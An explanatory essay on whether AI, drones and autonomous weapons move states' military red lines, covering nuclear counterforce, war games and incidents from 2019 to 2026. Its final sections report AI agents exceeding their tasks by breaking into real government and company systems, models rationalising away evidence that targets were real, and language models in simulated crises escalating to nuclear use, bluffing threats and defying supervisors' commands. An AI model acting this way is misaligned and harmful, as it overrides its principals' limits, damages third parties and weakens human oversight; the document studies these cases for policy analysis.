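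American leaders might consider a strike even if they didn't expect it to destroy every Russian or Chinese weapon. American policy has long assumed that losing two cities would be very different from losing twenty. A president who agreed might consider attacking in a desperate crisis with much less than a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and Moscow and Beijing have to plan for that possibility. Many academics think that a strike that left either country with a tenth of its weapons would be pointless, because that tenth could still devastate the United States.

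### Could AI make missile defence work?

An 80 per cent success rate is a generous assumption. A defence against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, predict the paths of perhaps hundreds of missiles and hit them in space. AI could speed up those predictions and help distinguish warheads from decoys. But it would need good data on an enemy's decoys, and the enemy could hide them or stage misleading missile tests. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors.

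Pimpale thinks AI could overcome this by making weapons cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can win by adding missiles. If AI did most of the engineering and paperwork, and the interceptor cost $100,000, the defence would have the advantage. He expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, and that a country with a large lead could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

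Pimpale's own figures make the larger savings look doubtful. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper manufacturing, and his example has the interceptor becoming a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale argues that parts are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them, so further savings are possible. But even a tenfold saving would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

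The Trump administration is already planning a missile shield, Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that it would need several thousand to tens of thousands of these interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States would have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit. Stein and colleagues also think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

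### Who is right about hidden missiles?

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was making nuclear forces harder to hide and protect, and that the United States should improve its ability to attack them. They had good historical evidence. At times during the Cold War, the US Navy followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. The American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but sensors have improved greatly since then.

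They still call finding mobile forces a major challenge, and they expect the most powerful countries to be able to keep some weapons safe. This would be harder for countries with small arsenals. An attacker with the same 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has a 37 per cent chance of destroying all of 100 launchers, but about a 90 per cent chance of destroying all of ten. AI could therefore threaten North Korea's arsenal even if it were nearly useless for disarming Russia.

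Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, set out the sceptics' case in a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs* and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They emphasise that the defender can respond, often cheaply, by putting netting over roads, building dummy launchers, driving the real ones faster, or playing recordings of submarines underwater. The attacker has to overcome all of these measures at once and also destroy the silos and bombers. Winter-Levy thinks US successes against Soviet submarines in the Cold War depended partly on the boats being noisy and having to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. Those successes never gave the United States a reliable way to disarm the Soviet Union.

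Technical studies of mobile missiles mostly support the sceptics. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) found that earlier work had assumed that states would operate their launchers badly. He concluded that the launchers could easily survive with simple changes to how they moved. His doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that countermeasures to space radar were cheap or already available. In a Chinese study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missiles continuously, but thought their survival was not guaranteed because the United States had so many warheads.

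At one of Geist and Lohn's workshops in 2017, a group made up mostly of nuclear experts thought AI could track an enemy's launchers. Surprisingly, another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed, because it is easy to make machine-learning systems detect things that aren't there. Geist has since gone further and argued that AI may help deception more than detection, making it a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

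The sceptics have the better argument about Russia and China for now, mainly because an attacker would have to destroy virtually all of either country's weapons to prevent retaliation. Their argument is weaker if AI improves faster than defenders can respond, which Winter-Levy accepts could create dangerous windows of vulnerability. Other states could see new satellites and interceptors, which would take years to build, but they might see no sign of software that made better use of existing data. A state could therefore lose much of its protection without knowing it, and even a state that was still protected could not be sure of it.

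### Why a mistaken belief could be enough

Suppose the attacker's AI is mediocre, and a strike would destroy only 50 of the 100 launchers. The other 50 would survive, so the attacker would have no reason to strike. But if the defender believes a strike would destroy 99, it expects to have one launcher left. In a crisis it might decide to fire as soon as its radars indicated an attack, even though it could have safely waited to be sure.

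The attacker can't easily correct this mistake. Revealing how its system works would help the defender hide its weapons, and the defender might not believe a claim that the system was poor. The attacker might not want to correct it either. Geist and Lohn point out that a state could use a rival's fear to extract concessions without ever threatening an attack.

An attacker that is unsure whether its AI works therefore has a strong reason to hold back, while the same doubt about the attacker's AI gives a defender a reason to prepare for the worst. James Fearon argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that even artificial general intelligence would not make a disarming strike reliable. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of such a strike could still lead a state to act. Rendall and colleagues similarly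 think that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger".

### What worried states have done so far

Russia has changed its forces because it feared American weapons, although not specifically because of AI. Around 2000 it planned to scrap its large Soviet-era missiles in silos and rely on mobile ones, but it later began developing Sarmat, a new large silo-based missile. Geist and Lohn think Russian leaders had lost confidence that the mobile missiles would survive. They also think Sarmat makes most sense if Russia intends to launch it before American warheads arrive, because silos are easy to find, though Russia has not stated this as its policy.

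Russia has also built weapons to get past missile defences. They include Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Vladimir Putin presented both in March 2018 as part of Russia's answer to American missile defences. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, so the missile is at most a hedge against future defences. The missile may also create a new danger, because Russia could launch it early in a crisis to keep it safe, and the United States might think an attack had begun.

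China has been building more warheads. Lieber and Press wrote in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (May 2023) that China was on track to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Both this growth and China's work on launching on warning of an attack would make sense for a state worried about a disarming strike. But China had a small arsenal and a growing rivalry with the United States before AI became a serious concern, and it has not publicly attributed the build-up to AI.

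China and Russia objected to the technologies involved in a joint statement in May 2025. They called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and complained that it would encourage weapons for destroying missiles before launch.

### How AI might move their red lines

Most of the changes analysts attribute to AI are still predictions. Pimpale expects states that fear a rival's lead in AI to build more weapons, rely more on launching on warning and compete over satellites. Building more launchers or decoys would be expensive and could start an arms race, but it would let a government wait during a crisis. If an attack had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all of them would be about 37 per cent for a state with 100 launchers and about 5 per cent for a state with 300.

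Launching on warning lowers the threshold for nuclear use because a state fires when it receives a report of an incoming attack, instead of waiting for a nuclear explosion. The report may be wrong, as in 1983, when a fault in the Soviet warning system produced a false report of an American attack. Geist and Lohn suggest that AI could make such errors rarer. But a government afraid of losing its missiles would still have only minutes to decide whether to believe the warning.

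A state might also let lower-ranking officers launch if they lost contact with the capital. Winter-Levy expects that fear of attacks on command systems could push states to do this, which would raise the risk of accidents. The idea is much older than AI. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter for a similar purpose. No public evidence shows that any state has delegated more launch authority because of AI.

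The newest kind of red line would be against surveillance. A state could decide that continuous tracking of its launchers was preparation for a first strike, and respond before anyone had fired. Russia's published conditions for nuclear use do not include surveillance, and for decades American and Russian arms treaties protected the satellites that each side used to count the other's missiles. Counting missiles can reassure both sides, but tracking every launcher continuously is mainly useful to an attacker. The same satellites could do both, so a state would have to guess how its rival was using the images.

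Such a line would be very hard to verify, and a state that couldn't verify it might act on suspicion. Lalwani notes that a state could shoot down satellites in a crisis to create gaps in coverage during which its launchers could move. It might do so to protect its missiles from a strike that the other side was never planning. If the satellites also helped to detect missile launches, shooting them down would risk the misinterpreted warning that Acton describes.

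## Do drones and autonomous weapons make states readier to use force?

Armed forces are sending drones on more and more missions that used to need a crew. Some analysts think this makes leaders readier to take risks, because shooting down a drone usually kills nobody. A government may send a drone over a rival's coast when it would never send a pilot, and the rival may shoot down the drone when it would have left the pilot alone. Leaders may not always make these decisions. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from the American research organisation CNA, warns that senior officers may supervise operators less closely when no crew is at risk. The opposing argument is that a state has less reason to hit back if it has lost only a machine.

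Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, thinks both are right. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to grow into wider fighting. He says they add "new rungs on the escalation ladder" (quoted in MIT Security Studies Program, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*), so states can hurt each other a little without going further.

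Whether drones make war less likely depends on whether they lower the risk from each incident by enough to offset any rise in the number of incidents. Suppose two states have two incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to serious fighting. The chance of serious fighting that year is about 19 per cent. If drones raise the number of incidents to ten and cut the risk of each to 2 per cent, the chance is about 18 per cent. With twenty incidents, it is about 33 per cent. These numbers are invented. The experiments so far give better evidence about how states respond to an incident than about how many incidents there will be.

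### What officers did when they lost a drone

For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran a war game seven times, varying only one factor. The 28 players all had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or with drones. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, each playing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. The games took place at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017 (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*).

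In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four Americans on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and two of them also planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike. They proposed protests, possible sanctions, a higher state of alert or a show of force. One concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike whichever aircraft they lost, all three would by chance have ended up in the group that lost a crew only about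 one time in 35.

Three of the four drone teams still worried that the loss would make them look weak. One team threatened to use force if it happened again and planned to send fighter jets to escort future drones, which would expose pilots to missile attack.

In the games, the attack on the crewed aircraft killed four people and the attack on the drone killed none, so the games alone can't separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of attacking a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario, also varying whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

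Neither design can show how a crisis would develop, because no opponent replied to the teams' plans. The players were Americans advising a commander, whereas a president would also have to think about voters. The Predator was also old and cheap, and one player joked that Katunia was helping the Air Force retire it. Officers might react very differently to losing a drone that was watching for a nuclear attack. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if losses mount, particularly in a country with few drones.

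The same restraint may encourage attacks. Lin-Greenberg reports from another of his war games that leaders who expect little retaliation may be more prone to shoot down a rival's drones. This is the moral hazard in his theory, and Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave, also applies it to the side that sends the drones.

None of these experiments was about AI. A human pilot flew the Predator remotely. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes separate randomised crisis games, held in early 2023, in which players faced rivals with different levels of AI. The level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This is consistent with leaders caring much more about who might die than about the software, although a game can miss an effthat a real crisis would reveal.

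### When the fighting does not stay among machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which both sides had large numbers of autonomous weapons. The game was set in a future East Asia dominated by China, which the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers had speculated that robots might destroy each other while "nobody even cares or notices".

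In a wargame described by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, China followed its AI's advice and blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The blockade baffled the Americans and failed. China then began attacking shipping with submarines and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China responded with a full missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which took casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

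China may have thought it risked little as long as it hit only machines. But its opponents had to attack something in reply, and they chose a crewed submarine. Wong said that after the first deaths, "It was a different game". Restraint over lost machines is therefore less useful when one side has automated more than the other.

According to the Sasakawa account, RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people do most of the fighting. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. A government might conclude from this result that it would lose if it adopted the safer arrangement.

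A single game is weak evidence that autonomous weapons make states readier to use force. RAND, which calls the report exploratory, did not run a second version with crewed ships and aircraft for comparison, so nobody knows whether the same players would have fought anyway. The machines' speed also caused escalation in the game that nobody intended, but that is a separate danger from leaders choosing force more readily.

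### Can a machine be a tripwire?

The American garrison in West Berlin, the usual example of a tripwire, was too small to hold the city. Schelling explained what the troops could do instead: "Bluntly, they can die." He thought no president could let the matter rest if they did. Machines can't serve as a tripwire in this way. If Lin-Greenberg's officers are any guide, a president who had lost only machines would find it much easier to do nothing.

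*The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues that small garrisons were never very good at deterring attacks either. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. After Americans died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew. Even Berlin is doubtful evidence that small garrisons deter, because archives opened since Schelling wrote indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin. On this view, a force must be large enough to change the result of the battle if it is to deter an attack. North Korea held back in 1949, when a substantial American force was in the South, and attacked in 1950, when only a small one remained.

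If that is right, an ally loses little when machines replace a token garrison, and it gains if there are enough machines to stop an invasion. NATO is planning something like this. It wants a zone along the border with Russia and Belarus where only uncrewed systems operate, with linked sensors, drones and long-range weapons to hit an invading army at once. It hopes to have the zone by the end of 2027, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* (2026). Manea (2026) interviewed the American officer who led the concept's development, and describes it as deterrence by denial. Defense News' *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026) quotes Jamie Murray, a British general serving with the Estonian Division, as saying that NATO had moved on from the tripwire.

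NATO is keeping its soldiers, and Latvian officers describe infantry and artillery supporting the drones. An invader would therefore still have to kill people, but later in the attack. The defence is weakest against an attack that stops before that point. Murray thought the most demanding challenge would be a Russian leader "nibbling a bit of any of our countries" and gambling that NATO would not react. If Russia took a few kilometres of the zone and destroyed only machines, every ally would have to decide whether to go to war over it.

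The strategist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1961 that a tripwire is there to involve outside nuclear powers, not to show that an attack has happened, which will be obvious. Sensors are very good at detecting an attack but do little to involve those powers. NATO wants sensors in one country to be able to trigger weapons in another, which might help because several allies could then be fighting from the first minutes. But its members disagree about when an autonomous sensor may fire a weapon, and a government that wanted to stay out could refuse permission.

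Players in RAND's game thought that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment. If both are true, the combination would be dangerous, because an ally could feel as safe as before while its enemy was less deterred. Altman worried that American troops on Kinmen would be provocative. Machines would provoke Beijing less, but they would also leave Washington freer to accept the island's loss.

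### Iran and the Global Hawk

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said it was over international waters, 34 kilometres from the nearest Iranian land. Hossein Salami, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, said "Borders are our red lines" and that an enemy who invaded them would not return, according to the United States Institute of Peace's record of the incident.

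Another Iranian commander said that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people on board had also entered Iranian airspace, and that Iran could have shot it down but did not. The United States denied that any of its aircraft had been there. If the Iranian story is accurate, Iran enforced its red line against the drone but not against the plane with a crew. If Iran invented the story, it still thought that sparing the crew would look responsible.

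The American red line was attacks on US forces in international airspace. Trump prepared strikes on three sites and called them off. He said he did so ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He thought that many deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone, and said that a man or woman on board "would have made a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack and announced more sanctions.

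That is unusually direct support for Lin-Greenberg's theory, but Trump had other reasons to hold back. He suspected that someone "loose and stupid" had fired without orders, and he had campaigned on ending wars. He also came close to attacking, so losing only a machine does not guarantee restraint.

A better comparison came six months later, on 27 December 2019, when a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed a militia backed by Iran, and two days later American aircraft bombed the militia, killing about 25 people. After a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, Trump had the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani killed. The president was the same and the adversary largely the same, and the obvious difference was that an American had died. But tension had also been building for months, and bombing a militia in Iraq was less risky than bombing Iran.

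AI had no known part in any of these decisions. A Global Hawk can follow a programmed route by itself, but a crew on the ground supervises it. Officers on the other side decided to fire.

### Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks that its agents had parked near Russian air bases, including one base in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Kyiv said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps ten of those destroyed. Many of the aircraft were long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so the attack came close to the line that Russia's doctrine draws against disrupting its nuclear response.

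Trump said that Putin had told him "very strongly" that Russia would have to respond. On 6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this a response to "terrorist acts". But Russia had launched 472 drones in the hours before the attack on its bombers, so the response was hard to distinguish from its usual heavy attacks.

The attack probably did not meet the condition in Russia's nuclear doctrine. Russia relies mainly on missiles and submarines to retaliate, and losing ten or twenty bombers would not have stopped it from doing so. The same bombers had also been firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, which made them an ordinary target in the war. If the condition was not met, Russia's restraint is no evidence that it would also hold back after an attack that did meet it.

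Uncrewed weapons mattered here mainly because they made the attack possible. Ukraine had no crewed aircraft that could have reached Siberia and come back. Its leaders were already fighting for the country's survival and did not need cheap drones to make them bolder. Pilots controlled the drones through Russian mobile networks. Ukraine's security service said that when some drones lost the signal, AI took over and completed the mission along a planned route. AI may therefore have increased the number of hits, but people chose the targets and the day. Russia's response did not depend on which drones had finished the flight without a pilot.

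### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down three or four, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. The incursion raised the question of NATO's best-known red line, its promise to treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Poland asked for consultations under a milder article of the treaty instead of invoking that promise, and NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border.

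Russia said it had not aimed at anything in Poland. Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course, and Trump thought it could have been a mistake. Polish ministers thought so many drones could not have strayed by accident. Most seem to have been unarmed decoys made of plywood and foam. If Russia did send them on purpose, it was a good example of salami tactics with drones, because Moscow could see how NATO's defences worked and still call the flights an error. That would have been much harder if Poland had captured Russian pilots.

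Nine days after that night, three crewed Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and NATO jets escorted them out without firing. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, then said that Poland would shoot down objects that clearly violated its territory but would think twice in less clear cases that could start a much sharper conflict. NATO was thus readier to use force against drones than against crewed aircraft, as the theory predicts, and neither incident led to fighting with Russia. But shooting at drones can endanger people on the ground. A house in eastern Poland lost its roof the night NATO fired on the drones, apparently to a missile from a Polish fighter. Chris Gent, a British general at NATO's land headquarters, told Defense News that where a falling drone might land had become a very real question in Latvia too.

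There is no public evidence that AI steered the drones into Poland. Decoys of this kind usually follow a route programmed before launch.

### Did the lines move?

A single incident doesn't show whether a red line has moved or was never as firm as the state claimed, because in both cases somebody crosses the line and the state doesn't carry out the threatened punishment. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the state responded to similar acts before and whether it changes its orders afterwards.

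By that test, the American line did not move in 2019. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance aircraft in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States sent a large fleet but did not strike. Its line against attacks on aircraft was therefore never automatic, even with a crew on board. The loss of the Global Hawk showed that American willingness to retaliate depended largely on whether people were aboard, which the official wording did not make clear. Lin-Greenberg describes a similar pattern between Turkey and Russia in 2015. Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone to Turkish fire in October, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed jet the next month.

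Poland is the best candidate for a state whose red line moved. In December 2023 a Russian missile spent about three minutes in Polish airspace before leaving, and nobody shot at it. In September 2025 Polish pilots fired at intruding drones, and Tusk announced a stricter policy within two weeks. Some of the change may be due to the number of intruders, since one missile that leaves is easier to overlook than 20 drones. Poland became readier to destroy drones over its own territory, but there was no sign that it or its allies had become readier to strike the launch sites.

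Military orders are better evidence of a state's red lines than its leaders' speeches. If NATO lets sensors along its border trigger fire on intruding drones without a government's approval each time, its red line against small incursions will have become firmer. If drones keep arriving and the allies start letting the harmless ones pass, the line will have softened. Attributing either change to AI would require a case in which a government excused or punished an attack because software had chosen the target, and no government did so in any of these three cases.

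## Could AI carry a state across a red line its leaders did not mean to cross?

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI AI agent broke into a data portal run by the Australian government. Its task was to research medical spending, and nobody had told it to attack anything. A state could likewise cross a rival's red line because an AI system did something its users never ordered. Leaders could also order the act themselves because an AI system gave them bad advice or left them too little time to check it. AI agents have already broken into real systems, but most of the evidence about AI advice in a crisis comes from simulations.

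### What the agents did

The OpenAI agent was an internal version that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then retrieved public and non-public data from a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or kept any access.

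OpenAI identified the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office found out nine days later, three months after the breach.

Australia responded much as it might to a negligent company. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament in October. A month later the government announced a regulator with power to penalise AI companies. It also accepted advice to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by a model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).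 The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) noted closer scrutiny of technology relations with the United States, but the government directed its anger at OpenAI.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real.

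Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September the company thought the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

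### How would a rival have read the same act in a crisis?

Australia is an American ally, and it learned of the breach from the company responsible. If the agent had instead entered a Chinese government network during a confrontation over Taiwan, and China had noticed at once, its analysts would have seen an intruder from the United States try one government system, fail, and move on to another. They could not have known from the network that the intruder was looking for figures on medical spending.

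American officials could not have reassured them, since OpenAI itself took almost two months to identify what its agent had done. Even a prompt explanation might have sounded like an excuse, because Chinese military writers have treated Western AI companies' abilities as an extension of American state power. The explanation might also have been wrong. Anthropic changed its account of its models' incidents within weeks, even though it could read the models' written reasoning and re-run the incidents. A foreign government would have only the traces in its own network to go on.

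A similar accident happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane, sent to collect air samples near the North Pole, strayed over the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, but it got home. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the plane could easily have been taken for a nuclear bomber. By then both leaders were looking for a way out of the crisis, which made it easier to accept that the pilot had got lost. A government that expected an attack might be much less willing to believe that an AI agent had crossed a red line by mistake.

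Still, breaking into a health statistics portal is far from crossing any state's red lines. Most such intrusions would look like ordinary spying, which governments resent but rarely answer with force. The risk would be far greater if an agent accidentally entered systems that warn of missiles or control nuclear weapons. None of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic described here came close to that.

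### Why cyber thresholds were already vague

The UN Charter forbids the use of force and allows self-defence against an armed attack, but it was written before computer networks existed. Many governments now judge a cyberattack by its effects, so they treat one that kills people or wrecks a dam as they would a bomb that did the same. They disagree about attacks that do no physical damage. France said in 2019 that such an attack could sometimes count as a use of force, while other governments have been more cautious.

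A test based on effects is also hard to apply during an intrusion. An intruder that has only copied files may be able to destroy them an hour later, so a victim that waits to see the effects may respond too late.

It also takes time to find out who is responsible. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American estimate. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military nearly eight months later, and Western governments responded mainly with sanctions and criminal charges. NotPetya involved no AI, but it is good evidence that a state's cyberweapon can spread far beyond its target, and that the victims may respond calmly if they are not already in a crisis with the attacker.

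When an autonomous system crosses a red line, the other state also has to work out whether anyone decided to cross it. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier paper by Sisson from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, lists possible sources of a military crisis involving AI, including an error in the model, a distorted signal, unauthorised use and a deliberate order. The other state sees only what the system did and the damage it caused, which may be the same in each case. Even if that state correctly identified the computers, the company and the model, it might still not know whether it was under attack.

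A state that had ordered an intrusion could exploit this uncertainty by blaming a faulty agent, an excuse that is much more plausible after the incidents of 2026. But if states use it falsely, a government that has had a real accident will find it harder to be believed.

### When is a state responsible for an AI system?

The usual guide to state responsibility is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for what its armed forces and agencies do, even when officials exceed their orders. The commission had people in mind, but the natural way to apply the rule to an AI system is to treat the system as a tool of whichever body is using it. A government could not then escape responsibility by saying that its military's AI agent had malfunctioned.

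A state is not normally responsible for a company's conduct. It becomes responsible if the company acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the government later adopts the act as its own. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986, when it held that American funding and training of rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. A contract with the Pentagon would therefore not by itself make the United States responsible for a company's actions. On the public facts, the United States was not responsible for the Medicare breach, since OpenAI was running the agent for its own purposes.

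States also have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state, although they disagree about how far this duty applies to cyber operations. Washington would be in a weaker position if it knew that an American company's agents were breaking into foreign networks and did nothing.

Britain came closer to direct responsibility. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. An American company built the model, but a British agency was using it, so the model's actions would probably count as Britain's. Whether those actions broke international law depends on what the model entered and what harm it did.

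An accident could even give the victim a right to use force. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought intention does not affect whether an operation is an armed attack. On that view, a runaway agent that caused many deaths could justify self-defence against a government that never wanted the attack. Force would still have to be necessary, and it would be hard to justify if that government was already shutting the agent down, though the victim would need time to find that out.

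### How quickly would leaders have to decide?

If an AI system disrupted nuclear command or began a military cyberattack, leaders in Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to judge whether the other government was behind it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both members of the American and Chinese dialogue, gave this warning in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang added that automated defences could make things worse if one country's software responded to suspicious activity and the other country mistook the response for an attack, then retaliated before anyone had worked out what happened. Sisson and Jiang both proposed safeguards, but neither government has publicly endorsed them.

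They were describing a possibility without estimating its likelihood, and Sisson's earlier paper acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to calculate the probability of such a crisis. A deadline of "minutes" is realistic if a state loses its missile warning, but most cyberattacks impose no such deadline. The victims of NotPetya took months to respond, and Australia didn't know for weeks that it had anything to respond to.

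However, a government can create a deadline for itself by letting software strike back without approval. Its leaders might then learn of the first exchange only after it was over. They would have made the important decision long before the crisis, when they set the software's rules, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about war.

### War games played by language models

To learn how AI would advise a government, researchers have had language models play the leaders. In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight invented countries. Each model played each of three scenarios ten times. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most models occasionally chose severe violence or nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared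 models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models tended to be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

Those models are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement.

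In 95 per cent of the games, at least one player reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher. Payne counts this as nuclear use, although two of the higher levels are only threats to destroy cities. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic one to surrender, and no player chose any of them.

The models often failed to stop at each other's red lines. They made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent backed down on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them. This figure probably understates how well the threats worked, because it leaves out opponents that held their position but avoided the forbidden act. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out, so its opponents had good reason to ignore them. Claude repeatedly threatened an all-out nuclear attack but never chose to launch one.

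In a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz summarise, researchers tested 12 models in simulations, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's explicit commands. This is the same problem the OpenAI agent had, with much higher stakes, though no government is known to have given a language model the means to launch weapons.

### Deadlines, wording and accidents

GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in all eight of its games with a deadline in Payne's study, and in one of the six without. But the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. In one, the players were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the more alarming scenarios.

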